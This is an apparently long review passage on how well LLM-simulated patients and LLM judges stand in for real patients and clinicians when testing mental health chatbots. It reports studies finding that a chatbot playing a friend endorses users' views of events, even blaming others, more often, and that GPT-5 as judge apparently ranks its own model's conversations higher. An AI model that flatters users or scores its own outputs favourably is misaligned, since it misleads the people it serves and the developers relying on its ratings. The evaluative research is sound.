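Changing the persona can also replace one distortion with another. Among forms with totals of 15 to 24, 42% of those from real people reported thoughts of death or self-harm, compared with 84% to 100% of the models' forms with the one-line persona and 0% to 20% with the CACTUS clients. When the interview script asked about such thoughts directly, 95% to 100% of the severity-only patients with at least moderate depression disclosed them. Models evidently will discuss the subject when asked, so Kuhlmeier and colleagues' patients may have been silent more because of the conversation than because of the models' safety training. Content filtering could produce a similar silence. The cloud provider's filter removed 79% of one patient model's answers to the question about such thoughts, and in a separate check it also blocked denials that repeated the question's wording.

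The best remedy was to decide the patient's symptoms outside the model. When the models put a real person's answers into words, two interviews with the same total score differed by 3.3 to 4.9 points on average, compared with 0.4 to 1.0 for patients defined only by severity. The first range is half to two thirds of the variation in the real profiles. Scores recovered from the transcripts also correlated with the originals at 0.70 to 0.83 across individual answers.

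The transcripts still lose some of the variation in the profiles, mainly because mild symptoms sound worse than the profiles specify. When a profile gave a symptom as present on "several days", the graduate students rated it higher 75% of the time. *A Voice-Enabled Virtual Patient System for Interactive Training in Standardized Clinical Assessment* (2025) describes a similar effect in a pilot study. Experienced clinicians scored the spoken patients close to their assigned symptom profiles, but the researchers suspected that vivid descriptions led raters to "round up".

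Developers who can't use real patients' answers can generate profiles with a statistical model. The researchers fitted a graded response model to NHANES data. This model assumes that each person has one underlying level of depression that determines how likely each answer is. The profiles it generated were as varied as real ones, and language models could put them into words about as well as real profiles, but they lacked the finer links between symptoms, such as the one between poor sleep and tiredness. A statistical model also did well in a study of workplace psychology surveys. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested 37 language models as survey respondents in Lithuanian, and a simple statistical model that reproduces how answers are distributed and correlated beat all of them on distribution, correlation and reliability.

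*Developing Virtual Personas from User-Level Social Media Data* (2026) uses a different source of real information, the anonymised posts of Italian Reddit users who reported depression or anxiety. These posts show how people describe their own problems, which the nine scores of a PHQ-9 profile can't. But unlike a PHQ-9 profile, they don't come with a known set of symptoms for checking an assessment tool's results.

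## Can clinicians tell whether a simulated patient is realistic?

Researchers found the uniform symptoms and sudden recoveries of LLM patients by counting across many conversations. Developers more often ask people to judge the patients, usually in one of three ways. Most have clinicians rate each patient's realism on a scale, sometimes with a list of faults to tick. Others run a Turing test, in which people try to tell simulated conversations from human ones. A few show people a transcript and several personas and ask which persona the model was playing.

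Ratings can pick up anything a clinician notices, including faults nobody thought to list, but they depend on what the clinician expects a patient to be like. A Turing test replaces that expectation with a direct comparison to human conversations, so it is only as good as those conversations. Matching detects when a model has drifted from its persona, but it doesn't test whether a real person like that persona would talk that way.

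### Telling simulated patients from people

In *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to simulate 44 patients. They started from transcripts of senior medical students interviewing resident doctors who were playing patients. They summarized the case in each transcript, gave the summary to the model, and had it answer the student's original questions. The abstract mentions 17 clinical categories, but all 44 cases were respiratory.

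Fifty psychology undergraduates then judged 20 excerpts, half with replies from the doctors and half with replies from the model. They correctly identified 42% of the simulated excerpts, below the 50% expected by chance, and 81% of the human ones. The researchers concluded that their simulated patients had met the classical criterion for passing a Turing test.

The students leaned heavily towards answering "human", so the 42% is misleading. Half of them had received a short hint that computer replies tend to be more formal, avoid "um" and "ah", and rarely repeat words.

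| | Human replies judged human | Simulated replies judged human | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | 78% | 68% | 55% |
| With the hint | 85% | 48% | 68% |

Without the hint, the students answered "human" 73% of the time. Someone who did that at random would identify 27% of the simulated replies, and the students identified 32%. The gap between the first two columns is a fairer measure, since it would be zero if the imitation were perfect. It was 10 points without the hint and 36 points with it, so a few sentences of advice were enough for the students to recognize many of the simulated patients.

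No clinicians took part in this test. A psychiatrist who has interviewed hundreds of patients may know better cues than the ones in the hint, or may not think to look for them. The human replies also came from doctors, so the students were comparing GPT-4o with doctors playing patients with a cough. *PSI-Bench* has the same weakness because it used crowd workers and actors. Matos and colleagues' testers were also right 55% of the time, but they had real patients for comparison.

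### Matching a transcript to its persona

Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) used simulated patients from PATIENT-Ψ in *TherapyGym*, a system for training and testing therapy chatbots. They asked one annotator to match 40 conversations to 10 candidate personas. The annotator matched all 40 correctly, compared with about four expected from guessing. The patients therefore kept to their personas closely enough to be told apart.

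A single detail can be enough to match a patient to a persona, though. In one published transcript, the patient talks about whether to confide in a man called Ivan, and that name could identify the persona even if everything else about the patient were wrong. Kira, a persona from Kuhlmeier and colleagues, would be easy to match from her lost job and her mother's illness, even if she never mentioned her suicidal thoughts.

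A perfect score may even be a bad sign. *TherapyGym* conversations have only five patient messages, and if a stranger can always tell who the patient is from those, the patient may be revealing too much too soon.

Sabour, Ng and colleagues (2026) set a harder matching task in *PATIENTACT*, a simulator from the group behind PatientHub. Annotators with a background in psychology read patient profiles and inferred two traits that the researchers had chosen in advance. They correctly inferred how the patient relates to people close to them 77.5% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the most common answer. They correctly inferred whether the patient's core belief was being unlovable, worthless or helpless 64.2% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. This is better evidence than a match on names and jobs, but the annotators read profiles, not conversations.

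### What a high realism rating means

*DIPSY* (Shin, Kang and colleagues, late 2026) built 345 simulated patients with 23 psychiatric disorders to test how well language models conduct diagnostic interviews. Three clinical psychologists rated 46 conversations from 1 to 5 and gave very high scores, averaging 4.85 for how realistically the profiles described symptoms, 4.65 for how realistic the conversations were, and 4.72 for how well the patients kept to their profiles.

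These figures are slightly inflated. For each conversation, the researchers used the score that most raters gave, which discards any dissenting score. The three psychologists' average scores for keeping to the profile were 3.93, 4.87 and 4.75, with a mean of 4.52. The researchers also excluded conversations with two weaker interviewing models because those models kept repeating questions and drew repetitive answers from the patient. The psychologists read Korean translations of English conversations and were told to ignore awkward phrasing that the translation might have caused. This avoids penalizing the simulator for translation errors, but awkward phrasing is also one of the main signs of an artificial patient.

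Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026), in *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, ran a stricter check, in which two psychology experts interviewed simulated patients in Persian rather than only reading transcripts. Their method, PsyCPG, turns a psychiatric record into a detailed patient profile. For each of 30 cases, one expert interviewed a patient built with PsyCPG and the other interviewed a patient made by giving the same model the raw record. Neither knew which version they had. The experts rated overall authenticity at 4.50 out of 5 for PsyCPG and 3.47 for the raw records.

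Neither group of researchers had clinicians rate real patients on the same form, so we don't know what a real patient would have scored, and a 4.5 doesn't show that a simulated patient is nearly real. Huang and colleagues also provide a reason to doubt that such ratings measure closeness to real people. They used a language model to expand PATIENT-Ψ's 106 personas, which clinical psychologists had written by hand, to more than 13,000. Reviewers then rated 20 generated personas and 20 originals for clinical plausibility, and the generated ones scored 4.70 while the originals scored 4.25. The generated personas can't be closer to the psychologists' patients than the originals were, so the reviewers were probably giving higher scores to profiles that look the way a case is supposed to look.

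A realism rating also doesn't show how the simulated patient affects the score of the tool under test. Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues (2026) collected clinicians' ratings of realism and empathy for *AgentClinic*, a benchmark in which a model questions a simulated patient and makes a diagnosis. They also varied the model that played the patient. GPT-4, as the doctor, diagnosed 52% of cases correctly when GPT-4 also played the patient, 48% with GPT-3.5 as the patient and 46% with Mixtral. The researchers think this is because the GPT-4 patient gave more detailed answers. A clinician could find all three patients believable without knowing that the doctor was more accurate with one of them.

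### How far raters agree

Raters agree well when they have something definite to check. Two clinical educators compared 1,094 exchanges with Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues' simulated patients against the case summaries, counting invented facts, omitted facts and needless repetitions. Their ICCs were 0.77 to 0.81. They judged 96.6% of the exchanges successful and found an invented fact in 2.8%, or one or two per interview of about 52 exchanges. In one of these, the model said that both of the patient's parents had had a heart attack, when only the mother had.

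Agreement is more mixed when raters judge whether a simulated patient seems real. The studies below measured agreement with different statistics, but on all of them 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Study | What people judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues | Realism and keeping to the profile, 46 conversations | 0.86 to 0.92 |
| Sabour and colleagues | Five qualities, including realism, 80 conversations | 0.41 to 0.53 |
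| Won and colleagues | Which of two replies was more lifelike, 41 pairs | 0.06 |

In the last of these, *Think Like a Doctor* (Won, Kook and Jo, 2026) asked three physicians to compare replies from PatientSim with replies from the researchers' own version of it, without knowing which was which. The physicians preferred the new version in 46.3% of judgements and the old one in 24.4%, and called the rest comparable. At least two of the three agreed in 70% of cases, less than the 78% expected if each had chosen at random among the three answers. A separate measure of agreement rose to 0.48 when the researchers kept only definite judgements in areas where the physicians felt confident.

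The high figures for *DIPSY* come partly from the statistic, Gwet's AC, which stays high when nearly every rating is the same. Suppose two raters read the same 100 transcripts and each calls five unrealistic, with no overlap. They agree on 90 transcripts. Gwet's AC for these ratings is 0.89, while Cohen's kappa, the more familiar measure, is −0.05. The raters agree that most of the transcripts are realistic, but they disagree about which ones aren't, and that disagreement matters more to a developer who wants to remove the bad patients.

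The same problem affects comparisons between experts and LLM judges. Shin and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 rate the same 46 conversations, and its agreement with the psychologists was 0.97 to 0.99. They took this as a reason to trust the model's ratings of about 2,000 more conversations. But its ratings of the profiles' realism averaged 4.98 out of 5, a total of one point below the maximum across all 46 cases, so a program that always answered 5 would have agreed with the psychologists almost as closely.

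In the study by Sabour and colleagues, whose conversations varied more in quality, the LLM judge's scores correlated with the human ones at only 0.09 to 0.37. The researchers also tested a simplified simulator that skips the step of working out how the patient feels and behaves before replying. The judge, GPT-5.4, scored this version higher than the full one on all five qualities, while human raters scored it lower on all five. For realism, people gave the full version 4.15 and the simplified one 3.55, while the judge gave them 3.85 and 3.92. A team that relied on the judge would have chosen the version people rated worse. One possible reason is that the patients ran on GPT-4o, an older model from the same company, and the judge may favour that family's default style.

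### Does it matter if raters know?

Mohammadi and colleagues told their experts on the rating form that the patient was a language model. Kuhlmeier and colleagues told their clinicians only afterwards, and got much lower ratings for authenticity. We can't tell from these two results whether knowing made a difference, because the studies used different simulators, scales and languages.

Knowing that a patient is simulated could raise or lower an expert's ratings. The expert may look harder for stilted phrases, or may give a 5 because the patient is impressive for a machine. The hint in Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues' study is related evidence because it changed how students judged the same kind of excerpt, but it told them what to look for, not whether a given patient was simulated. A cleaner experiment would give two groups of clinicians the same transcripts, some from real patients,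 and tell only one group which were simulated.

Whatever the effect is, it should distort comparisons less than absolute scores. Mohammadi and colleagues' experts knew that every patient was simulated but not which method had produced it, so their expectations applied to both versions. PsyCPG's one-point lead over the raw records is therefore more trustworthy than the absolute score of 4.50.

### Why believable patients can make an unrepresentative set

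A clinician who calls a transcript realistic is saying that a patient like this could exist. A good test also needs each kind of patient to turn up about as often as in real life, which nobody can judge from a single transcript.

Clinicians can find each simulated patient realistic and still miss that the group is not. In *The Average Patient*, nearly all simulated patients with fairly high totals had all eight symptoms other than suicidal thoughts, compared with up to 60% of real people with such totals. A clinician who reads about one such patient should therefore call the case realistic. Even four in a row, roughly the number of transcripts each of Kuhlmeier and colleagues' raters read, wouldn't be very suspicious, because if 60% of real patients have all eight symptoms, that would happen 13% of the time (0.6⁴). Forty-eight in a row would happen only about twice in 100 billion times (0.6⁴⁸),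 but a rater who reads four transcripts can't see that pattern.

Checking each simulated patient for accuracy can make the whole set less representative. Mohammadi and colleagues began with 320 psychiatric records and had a language model check every generated profile against its record. They discarded profiles with unresolved problems, which left 212. Of the 40 cases of obsessive-compulsive and related disorders, 38 passed, but only 36 of 76 mood disorder cases did, so the check removed more than half of the patients with conditions such as depression. Only three of the 212 remaining patients were 45 or older. The researchers report all this, but an expert interviewing one believable patient at a time would have had no way to notice it.

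Some researchers do check how much simulated patients vary. Shin and colleagues compared the wording of 15 simulated patients who had the same disorder with that of 15 who had different disorders, and found that the first group's wording was 78% to 93% as varied as the second's. This suggests that the patients weren't reciting a template, but we can't conclude that they vary as much as real people, because both groups were simulated. Every profile also fully met the diagnostic criteria for its disorder, so the set had none of the borderline cases that make diagnosis difficult.

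Sabour and colleagues asked each annotator, after 12 profiles, how distinct the people seemed, and the average rating was 4.2 out of 5. Asking about a group of profiles is the right approach, but the researchers built the profiles from 40 different situations they had written by hand, which may explain some of the variety. Different life stories can hide similar illnesses, as the short biographies in *The Average Patient* did.

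Clinicians' experience is a skewed sample too. Mohammadi and colleagues cite an estimate that only 9.1% of people with major depression worldwide received even minimally adequate treatment in 2021, so most people with the illness never become the patients that clinicians learn from. Patients who stay in treatment also take up most of a therapist's time. Suppose half of a therapist's new patients leave after two sessions and half stay for 20. Those who stay will fill 91% of the appointments and shape the therapist's idea of a typical patient. Many users of a public chatbot will be people who left treatment early or never received adequate care. A simulated patient who is willing, articulate and still there at the end may look realistic to a therapist because it resembles the patients who stay.

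### Faults that reviewers do catch

Experts are much better at finding particular faults in a simulated patient than at certifying that it is realistic. In Mohammadi and colleagues' study, experts could flag five kinds of error in each interview. They flagged 16 of the 30 interviews with patients made from raw records. The most common errors were artificial expression, such as talking like a clinician or an assistant (12 interviews), and disclosing too much or showing too much insight (11). With PsyCPG, these two errors fell to 2 and 3 interviews, and experts flagged only 4 interviews in total.

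PsyCPG improved on the raw records partly because its designers set out to fix faults that earlier researchers had described. Its profiles label every fact by when the patient may reveal it: freely, when the topic comes up, only if asked directly, or not at first. The patients may volunteer 404 of the 2,480 facts in the accepted profiles. The experts' first diagnosis matched the intended one in 29 of 30 interviews, up from 24, so holding facts back did not make the cases too hard to diagnose. One possible drawback is that the generator sees the diagnostic criteria when it writes a profile, which the researchers acknowledge can make a case clearer than its source.

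Sabour and colleagues had a similar complaint, that simulated clients are too cooperative. Their simulator keeps a trust score that rises or falls after each therapist message. The patient will mention poor sleep early on but withholds painful memories until trust is high, and may go quiet, change the subject or object if the therapist pushes. Raters who didn't know which simulator they were reading rated its realism 4.15, compared with 3.52 for PATIENT-Ψ, the next best. When the researchers made every memory available from the start, the rating for how naturally patients disclosed things fell from 4.15 to 3.22.

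After interviewing physicians, Won and colleagues made PatientSim's patients vaguer about where a symptom was, when it began and what made it worse. The reviewing physicians said this vagueness helped make the conversations feel authentic. Two physicians who read ten complete conversations still found faults, including symptoms that appeared abruptly near the end and patients who offered their own diagnosis, such as one who linked a symptom to an earlier blood clot.

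After the interviews, the researchers deliberately let articulate simulated patients guess at the cause of a symptom they couldn't describe well. Real patients sometimes do this too, so the disagreement is about how often. To resolve it, someone would need to count how often patients suggest their own diagnosis in recorded consultations, rather than ask another panel of physicians to read ten conversations.

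## How far can clinicians' ratings of a transcript stand in for the patient's experience and outcome?

Clinicians often disagree about whether a simulated patient seems real, but the main result of a study like the one by Kuhlmeier and colleagues is the clinicians' rating of the chatbot. That rating can stand in for a patient's outcome only if other clinicians would give a similar rating and patients do better after sessions that clinicians rate highly.

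### What one clinician's rating is worth

*Should We Trust our Judgments about the Proficiency of Motivational Interviewing Counselors?* (Dunn, Darnell and colleagues, 2014) uses 10,000 simulated counsellors to estimate how often unreliable ratings lead to the wrong decision about a counsellor. The counsellors were rated on one measure from motivational interviewing, the ratio of reflections (statements that show the counsellor has understood) to questions, and needed a ratio of at least 1 to pass. Because the counsellors were simulated, the researchers knew each one's true score and could add rating errors of any size. When the reliability of the ratings was 0.5, 11% of the counsellors passed when they should have failed, and 3% failed when they should have passed. At a reliability of 0.9, the figures fell to 4% and 2%.

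Kuhlmeier and colleagues' ICC of 0.55 is close to the worse of these two cases. Most of the errors happen near the pass mark, where small differences between raters determine the result.

Ratings also depend on who makes them. Martino and colleagues (2009), in *Correspondence of motivational enhancement treatment integrity ratings among therapists, supervisors, and observers*, compared the three groups' ratings of therapists in community drug programmes. The groups agreed reasonably well on whether the therapist had used several basic techniques, but therapists and supervisors rated the therapists' adherence and competence more favourably than outside observers did. Developers who rate their own chatbot are in much the same position as those therapists, so Kuhlmeier and colleagues were right to recruit clinicians who hadn't worked on theirs.

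Averaging several raters reduces the error. Suppose that ratings vary because sessions differ in quality (variance T) and because raters make errors (variance E). The reliability of one rating is then ρ = T/(T + E). If k raters make independent errors, the error variance of their average is only E/k. Replacing E with E/k and rearranging gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

reliability of the average of k raters = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

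For ρ = 0.55 and three raters, this is 1.65/2.10, or about 0.79. The table also shows the result for ρ = 0.27, the value found for three psychiatrists in a study described below.

| Raters per session | One rater's reliability is 0.55 | One rater's reliability is 0.27 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 0.91 | 0.75 |

Kuhlmeier and colleagues' estimate of 0.55 for the reliability of a single rater had an interval from 0.15 to 0.80, so the reliability of three raters' average could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.92.

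With one rater per session, researchers can't tell whether a low rating reflects a strict clinician or a poor session. Adding sessions doesn't reduce the error from clinicians' leniency if the same few clinicians rate them. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that leniency has a standard deviation of 0.6 points across clinicians. The average leniency of ten clinicians then has a standard error of 0.6/√10, or 0.19 points, whether they rate 48 sessions or 4,800. Researchers comparing two versions of a chatbot should have the same clinicians rate both, so that most of the leniency cancels.

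Researchers who want only the chatbot's average score usually learn more from having clinicians rate a new session than from having them rate an old one again. They need second ratings to find out which sessions went wrong, or to test whether ratings of individual sessions predict what happened to the patients.

### Why some studies report close agreement and others almost none

Studies of AI mental health tools report intraclass correlations (ICCs) from below 0.1 to nearly 0.9, and much of the difference comes from the material rated. The ICC is the share of the total variation in ratings that comes from differences between sessions, so it rises when the sessions differ more, even if the raters are no better. If raters' errors have a variance of 1, their ICC will be 0.8 (4/5) on sessions whose quality has a variance of 4, but 0.33 (0.5/1.5) on sessions with a variance of 0.5.

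Kamaleddin, Mirjalili and colleagues (2026), in *Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Psychotherapy Fidelity Assessment*, had one language model play a student therapist and another play the patient. They told the student model to act as a novice, an intermediate or an expert. Sixteen people rated ten transcripts for each of two therapies, and their agreement (ICC) was 0.87 for motivational interviewing and 0.77 for cognitive behavioural therapy. Only three of the raters were physicians with experience of these therapies, and the researchers recruited the other 13 online. The raters probably agreed closely because the students were so different. For motivational interviewing, the researchers' LLM judge gave novices an average of 1.2 and experts 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 5.

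Psychiatrists rating more similar material agreed far less. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists trained together on the rating scales for 90 minutes, then rated 360 replies from four language models to invented messages about mental health. Even so, the ICC for a single rater ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across eight qualities and was 0.27 overall. For the average of all three raters, the overall ICC was 0.53, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts.

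The psychiatrists differed partly because they wanted different things from a chatbot. One gave high marks for setting boundaries only to replies that explicitly reminded the user they came from an AI, and so gave 92% of the replies a 2 out of 5. Another was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The stricter psychiatrist gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that this one gave a 4. They disagreed most about replies on hallucinations, suicide and self-harm.

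Adding more psychiatrists would make the average more stable, but it would still combine incompatible standards. Jafari and colleagues argue that such an average reflects no expert's actual judgement. That seems right for boundaries, where an average of 3 would mean neither that the reply contained a reminder nor that it didn't need one. Researchers could avoid this by deciding beforehand whether the reminder is required, then asking raters only whether it is there.

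*CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these studies, found much closer agreement. Researchers at the University of Southern California recruited 100 mental health professionals to rate answers to 100 real questions from a public counselling forum. Each question had four answers, three from language models and one from a therapist on the forum, and five professionals rated all four without knowing their sources. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement by chance, averaged between 0.72 and 0.83 for the five qualities rated on a scale.

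These raters had an easier task because they could compare four answers to the same question, and the answers differed a lot. Average overall quality ranged from 2.60 out of 5 for the forum therapists to 4.29 for Meta's Llama 3.3. Developers choosing between two similar drafts of a chatbot can expect rater agreement closer to that of the three psychiatrists.

Answers with high overall scores could also have serious faults. The professionals rated Llama 3.3 best of the three models overall, but flagged its answers most often (14%) for advice that only a licensed professional should give, such as recommending a therapy technique.

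### Do patients do better after highly rated sessions?

Psychotherapy researchers have tested this many times with human therapists. In *Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome*, Webb, DeRubeis and Barber (2010) combined the studies available at the time. They thought the results might mean that adherence and competence have little effect on whether symptoms improve, but warned that the findings varied too much between studies to rely on the average.

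Later meta-analyses have found somewhat stronger links for some treatments. The table gives the correlations between ratings of therapists and their patients' outcomes. The last column converts each correlation into the chance that, of two patients, the one whose therapist was rated higher also did better. A chance of 50% would mean that the ratings don't help predict which patient did better. The conversion assumes that ratings and outcomes follow bell curves.

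| What raters judged | Correlation with outcome | Chance that the higher rating goes with the better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Competence, many kinds of therapy | 0.03 to 0.17 | 51% to 55% |
| Adherence, therapy for children and adolescents | 0.10 | 53% |
| Competence, cognitive behavioural therapy for various disorders | 0.24 | 58% |
| Competence, cognitive behavioural therapy for depression | 0.38 | 62% |

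The figure for children comes from a meta-analysis of 29 results by Collyer and colleagues (2019), and the others come from a summary by Bergvall and colleagues. The link is strongest for depression, which is encouraging for a tool like Kuhlmeier and colleagues' chatbot, though the treatment was different. Even for depression, a higher rating only modestly predicts which patient will do better.

As with role-play, poor reliability may explain some of the weak correlation between ratings and outcomes. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.55 and the outcome questionnaire 0.8, an observed correlation of 0.17 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.26 (0.17/√(0.55 × 0.8)). That is a meaningful increase, but an observed correlation of 0.05 would rise only to 0.08.

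These studies also include few bad therapists, which makes it hard to detect any effect of skill on outcome. In *Adherence, Competence, and Alliance as Predictors of Long-term Outcomes*, a study of cognitive behavioural therapy for anxious young people, every therapist's average rating was above the researchers' minimum for adequate treatment. *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation* describes an earlier study that found no steady relationship between competence and outcome, although patients of the most competent 10% of therapists did best and those of the least competent 10% did worst. Ratings might therefore be more useful for catching a very bad chatbot than for choosing between two decent ones. Quality probably varies more among chatbots than among trained therapists, which would make ratings more informative, but nobody has tested this.

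Some researchers suspect that moderate adherence to a protocol works best, because therapists who follow it rigidly have little room to respond to the individual patient. This is a particular concern for a chatbot that has to go through seven phases in a fixed order, because a scale based on the protocol may give it high scores for this rigidity.

Other studies support the use of ratings. Martino, Ball and colleagues (2008) found that ratings of motivational enhancement therapy were related to how much clients' motivation grew during the session and to the percentage of their drug tests that were negative. But a client who arrives ready to change may be more likely to stay off drugs and, as Imel and colleagues found, can also make the therapist look more skilful. Ratings could therefore correlate with outcomes even if the therapist's skill made no difference.

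The human studies also mostly compare therapists who deliver the same treatment with varying skill, so they don't show whether a change that raises a chatbot's score helps its users. New instructions may raise the score only by making the chatbot follow the rating scale more closely.

### What a transcript leaves out

A transcript of a text chatbot contains everything the chatbot told the patient, so clinicians miss less than they would in a transcript of a human therapist, which leaves out tone of voice and facial expressions. They can check whether the chatbot assessed mood, explained the treatment or agreed a plan, but all they see of the patient is what the patient chose to type.

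Patients' feelings about a session are hard to infer from how well the therapist performed. In the study of anxious young people, 133 patients rated the alliance, which is the quality of their working relationship with the therapist. Their ratings correlated at 0.20 with observers' ratings of the therapist's competence and at 0.11 with ratings of adherence. Even though the therapists had been in the sessions, their own ratings of the alliance correlated with the patients' at only 0.15.

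Much of the treatment also happens after the transcript ends. In behavioural activation, the patient has to go for the planned walk and notice whether it helped. *The Internet Intervention Patient Adherence Scale for Guided Internet-Delivered Behavioral Interventions* summarises evidence from cognitive behavioural therapy that patients who do their homework tend to have better outcomes, though the size of the effect varies a lot between studies. Clinicians could give a chatbot full marks for planning an activity without knowing that the patient never did it. They also can't see whether the patient came back for another session or felt better a month later, and when a language model plays the patient, none of these things happens.

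Asking ordinary people to rate the replies doesn't solve the problem, because people can like a reply that may not be good for them. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. As a friend, it endorsed the user's view of events more often, for example by agreeing that someone else was to blame. As a therapist, it did this less often and offered other interpretations more often.

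The researchers then showed 90 of the replies to 94 US adults, who rated the friend and the therapist almost equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 out of 4). By majority vote, these readers missed 12 of the 30 endorsements that two clinically trained raters had both identified. The clinically trained raters agreed with each other less about endorsement than about other features (0.40, compared with 0.80 for whether a reply was comforting).

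Endorsement may explain part of the review gap for chatbots that agree with everything, like the one that accepted the evening nap. But Chi and colleagues didn't measure whether endorsement made anyone worse, and their readers weren't asking for help with their own distress. Agreeing can also be supportive when the user is right.

### Questionnaires filled in by simulated patients

When no real patient takes part, one option is to have the simulated patient rate the session. *Towards a Client-Centered Assessment of LLM Therapists by Client Simulation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for this called ClientCAST. A language model reads the transcript of a counselling session between two people and extracts a profile of the client, including problems, symptoms and personality. It then plays that client in a new session with the tool under test. Afterwards it fills in five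 questionnaires that psychologists give to real clients, about the alliance with the therapist, the client's progress and how the session felt.

To test the method, the researchers had simulated clients fill in the questionnaires about 300 existing sessions, 213 labeled high quality and 87 labeled low quality. The simulated clients' ratings of progress and alliance differed clearly between the two groups, especially when the model was Claude 3 or Llama 3, but their ratings of how positive and how emotionally aroused they felt did not. Wang and colleagues think this is reasonable, because a good session that explores a painful subject may not feel pleasant.

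The simulated clients' stated problems and symptoms stayed fairly consistent when they talked to a new therapist, but their personality traits were less consistent. Resistance towards the therapist was among the least consistent traits, and it is one of those that should most affect how a client rates the alliance.

The test shows that a model can tell good counselling from bad when it reads a transcript, which an LLM judge can also do. It doesn't show that the model's answers resemble what the client would have written. Nobody asked the real clients to fill in the same questionnaires, and since the sessions came from publicly available videos, the clients may never have filled in any. To support the method, Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a language model's ratings of the alliance agreed with people's ratings better than clients and therapists agreed with each other. That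 may be weak support, because clients and therapists may hardly agree at all, as the young people with anxiety showed.

ClientCAST gave language models acting as therapists alliance scores comparable to those of human counsellors in sessions labelled high quality. The chatbots may have been good at building a relationship, or simulated clients may be easily pleased. To find out which, researchers would need to collect questionnaires from real clients and check whether simulated clients, given transcripts of those clients' sessions, answer the same way.

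### Language models as judges

LLM judges are popular because they can rate every session in minutes, while clinicians are slow and expensive. The usual evidence for them is that they agree with clinicians. Kamaleddin and colleagues report an ICC of 0.96 between their judge and the average of the 16 human raters for motivational interviewing, and 0.93 for cognitive behavioural therapy. As with agreement between people, high agreement between a judge and clinicians is much easier to achieve when the sessions differ greatly from one another.

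*MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to play 50 patients, each of whom talks with every tool under test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rates each conversation from 1 to 6 on five qualities. To check its ratings, four psychologists also rated conversations between 20 simulated patients and three chatbots.

The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares how two raters order every pair of conversations. If there are no ties, a tau of 0 means that the raters put half of the pairs in the same order, and a tau of 1 means all of them. The psychologists' agreement with one another ranged from 0.12 to 0.39, or 56% to 69% of pairs. The judge's agreement with each psychologist ranged from 0.16 to 0.42, or 58% to 71%. The researchers conclude that the judge correlates strongly with human experts. It agreed with the psychologists about as well as they agreed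 with one another, but the lowest agreement between psychologists, 56% of pairs, is close to the 50% expected by chance.

The judge was more dependable for ranking chatbots over many conversations. Of the 66 pairs among the 12 benchmarked models, 60 kept the same order when GPT-5 replaced Claude as the judge, and 57 did when Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge. The scores themselves changed more. GPT-5 seemed to favour its own conversations, ranking them higher than Claude had in 72% of cases, although Gemini ranked its own slightly lower. A developer should therefore avoid using a judge from the same family as the chatbot.

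Averaging repeated ratings from an AI judge doesn't remove the model's bias. The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that raters make independent errors, but 100 runs of the same model share the same bias. Their average will therefore be very stable, though it may still be wrong.

LLM judges also miss faults that people notice. In CounselBench, nine LLM judges rated the same answers as the professionals, and most gave higher scores. All nine gave every source the lowest possible score for toxicity. Most found none of the sentences that at least two professionals had flagged as toxic or factually wrong.

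Professionals then wrote 120 questions designed to provoke six faults, such as recommending a medication. Li and colleagues asked judges whether each of 1,080 answers had the relevant fault, and the judges were right in 63% to 74% of cases. But human raters found the faults in only about 26% of the answers, so a judge that always answered "no" would have been right about 74% of the time.

Some of the LLM judges in CounselBench are now old, and newer ones may do better. Chi and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-Max, whose agreement with the average of the two clinically trained raters was between 0.63 and 0.72. They also gave the judges nine specific, defined behaviours to look for, which probably helped. The sample was only 60 replies.

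Checking a judge against more clinicians would make such results more convincing. In *How do we understand when AI chatbots fail*, a therapist who writes as epachesky counted the clinicians whose ratings developers used to check the judges in three recent mental health benchmarks. MindEval used four, another used six, and the third apparently used none.

A judge that matched clinicians perfectly would have the same review gap, and an imperfect match doesn't guarantee any link to outcomes. Suppose a judge's ratings correlate at 0.8 with clinicians' ratings, which correlate at 0.17 with patients' outcomes. If the judge's departures from the clinicians are unrelated to the outcome, its own correlation with outcomes will be 0.8 × 0.17, or about 0.14. But the departures may well be related to the outcome, and the two figures allow any correlation between the judge and the outcome from −0.46 to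 0.73. The judge could therefore predict recovery better than the clinicians do, or tend to give higher ratings to sessions that help less. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that ratings like theirs remain a proxy for whether patients get better, and they leave open whether an automatic benchmark can predict that improvement.

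## What happened when the same AI system was tested with simulated and with real people?

The most direct way to test simulated patients is to give one tool to both simulated and real users and compare the results. Researchers have done this for medical advice and customer service, and Google has tried a medical chatbot on actors and later on patients. The comparison is looser for therapy because the researchers who recruited real people tested a different chatbot.

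### Ten medical cases, with people and with language models

Bean and colleagues had their 1,298 volunteers work through ten medical scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student develops a very severe headache at the cinema. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and revised them until they agreed which of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, was best. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The volunteers had to choose a course of action and name the conditions they had considered. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while most of the control group used a search engine or a website they trusted.

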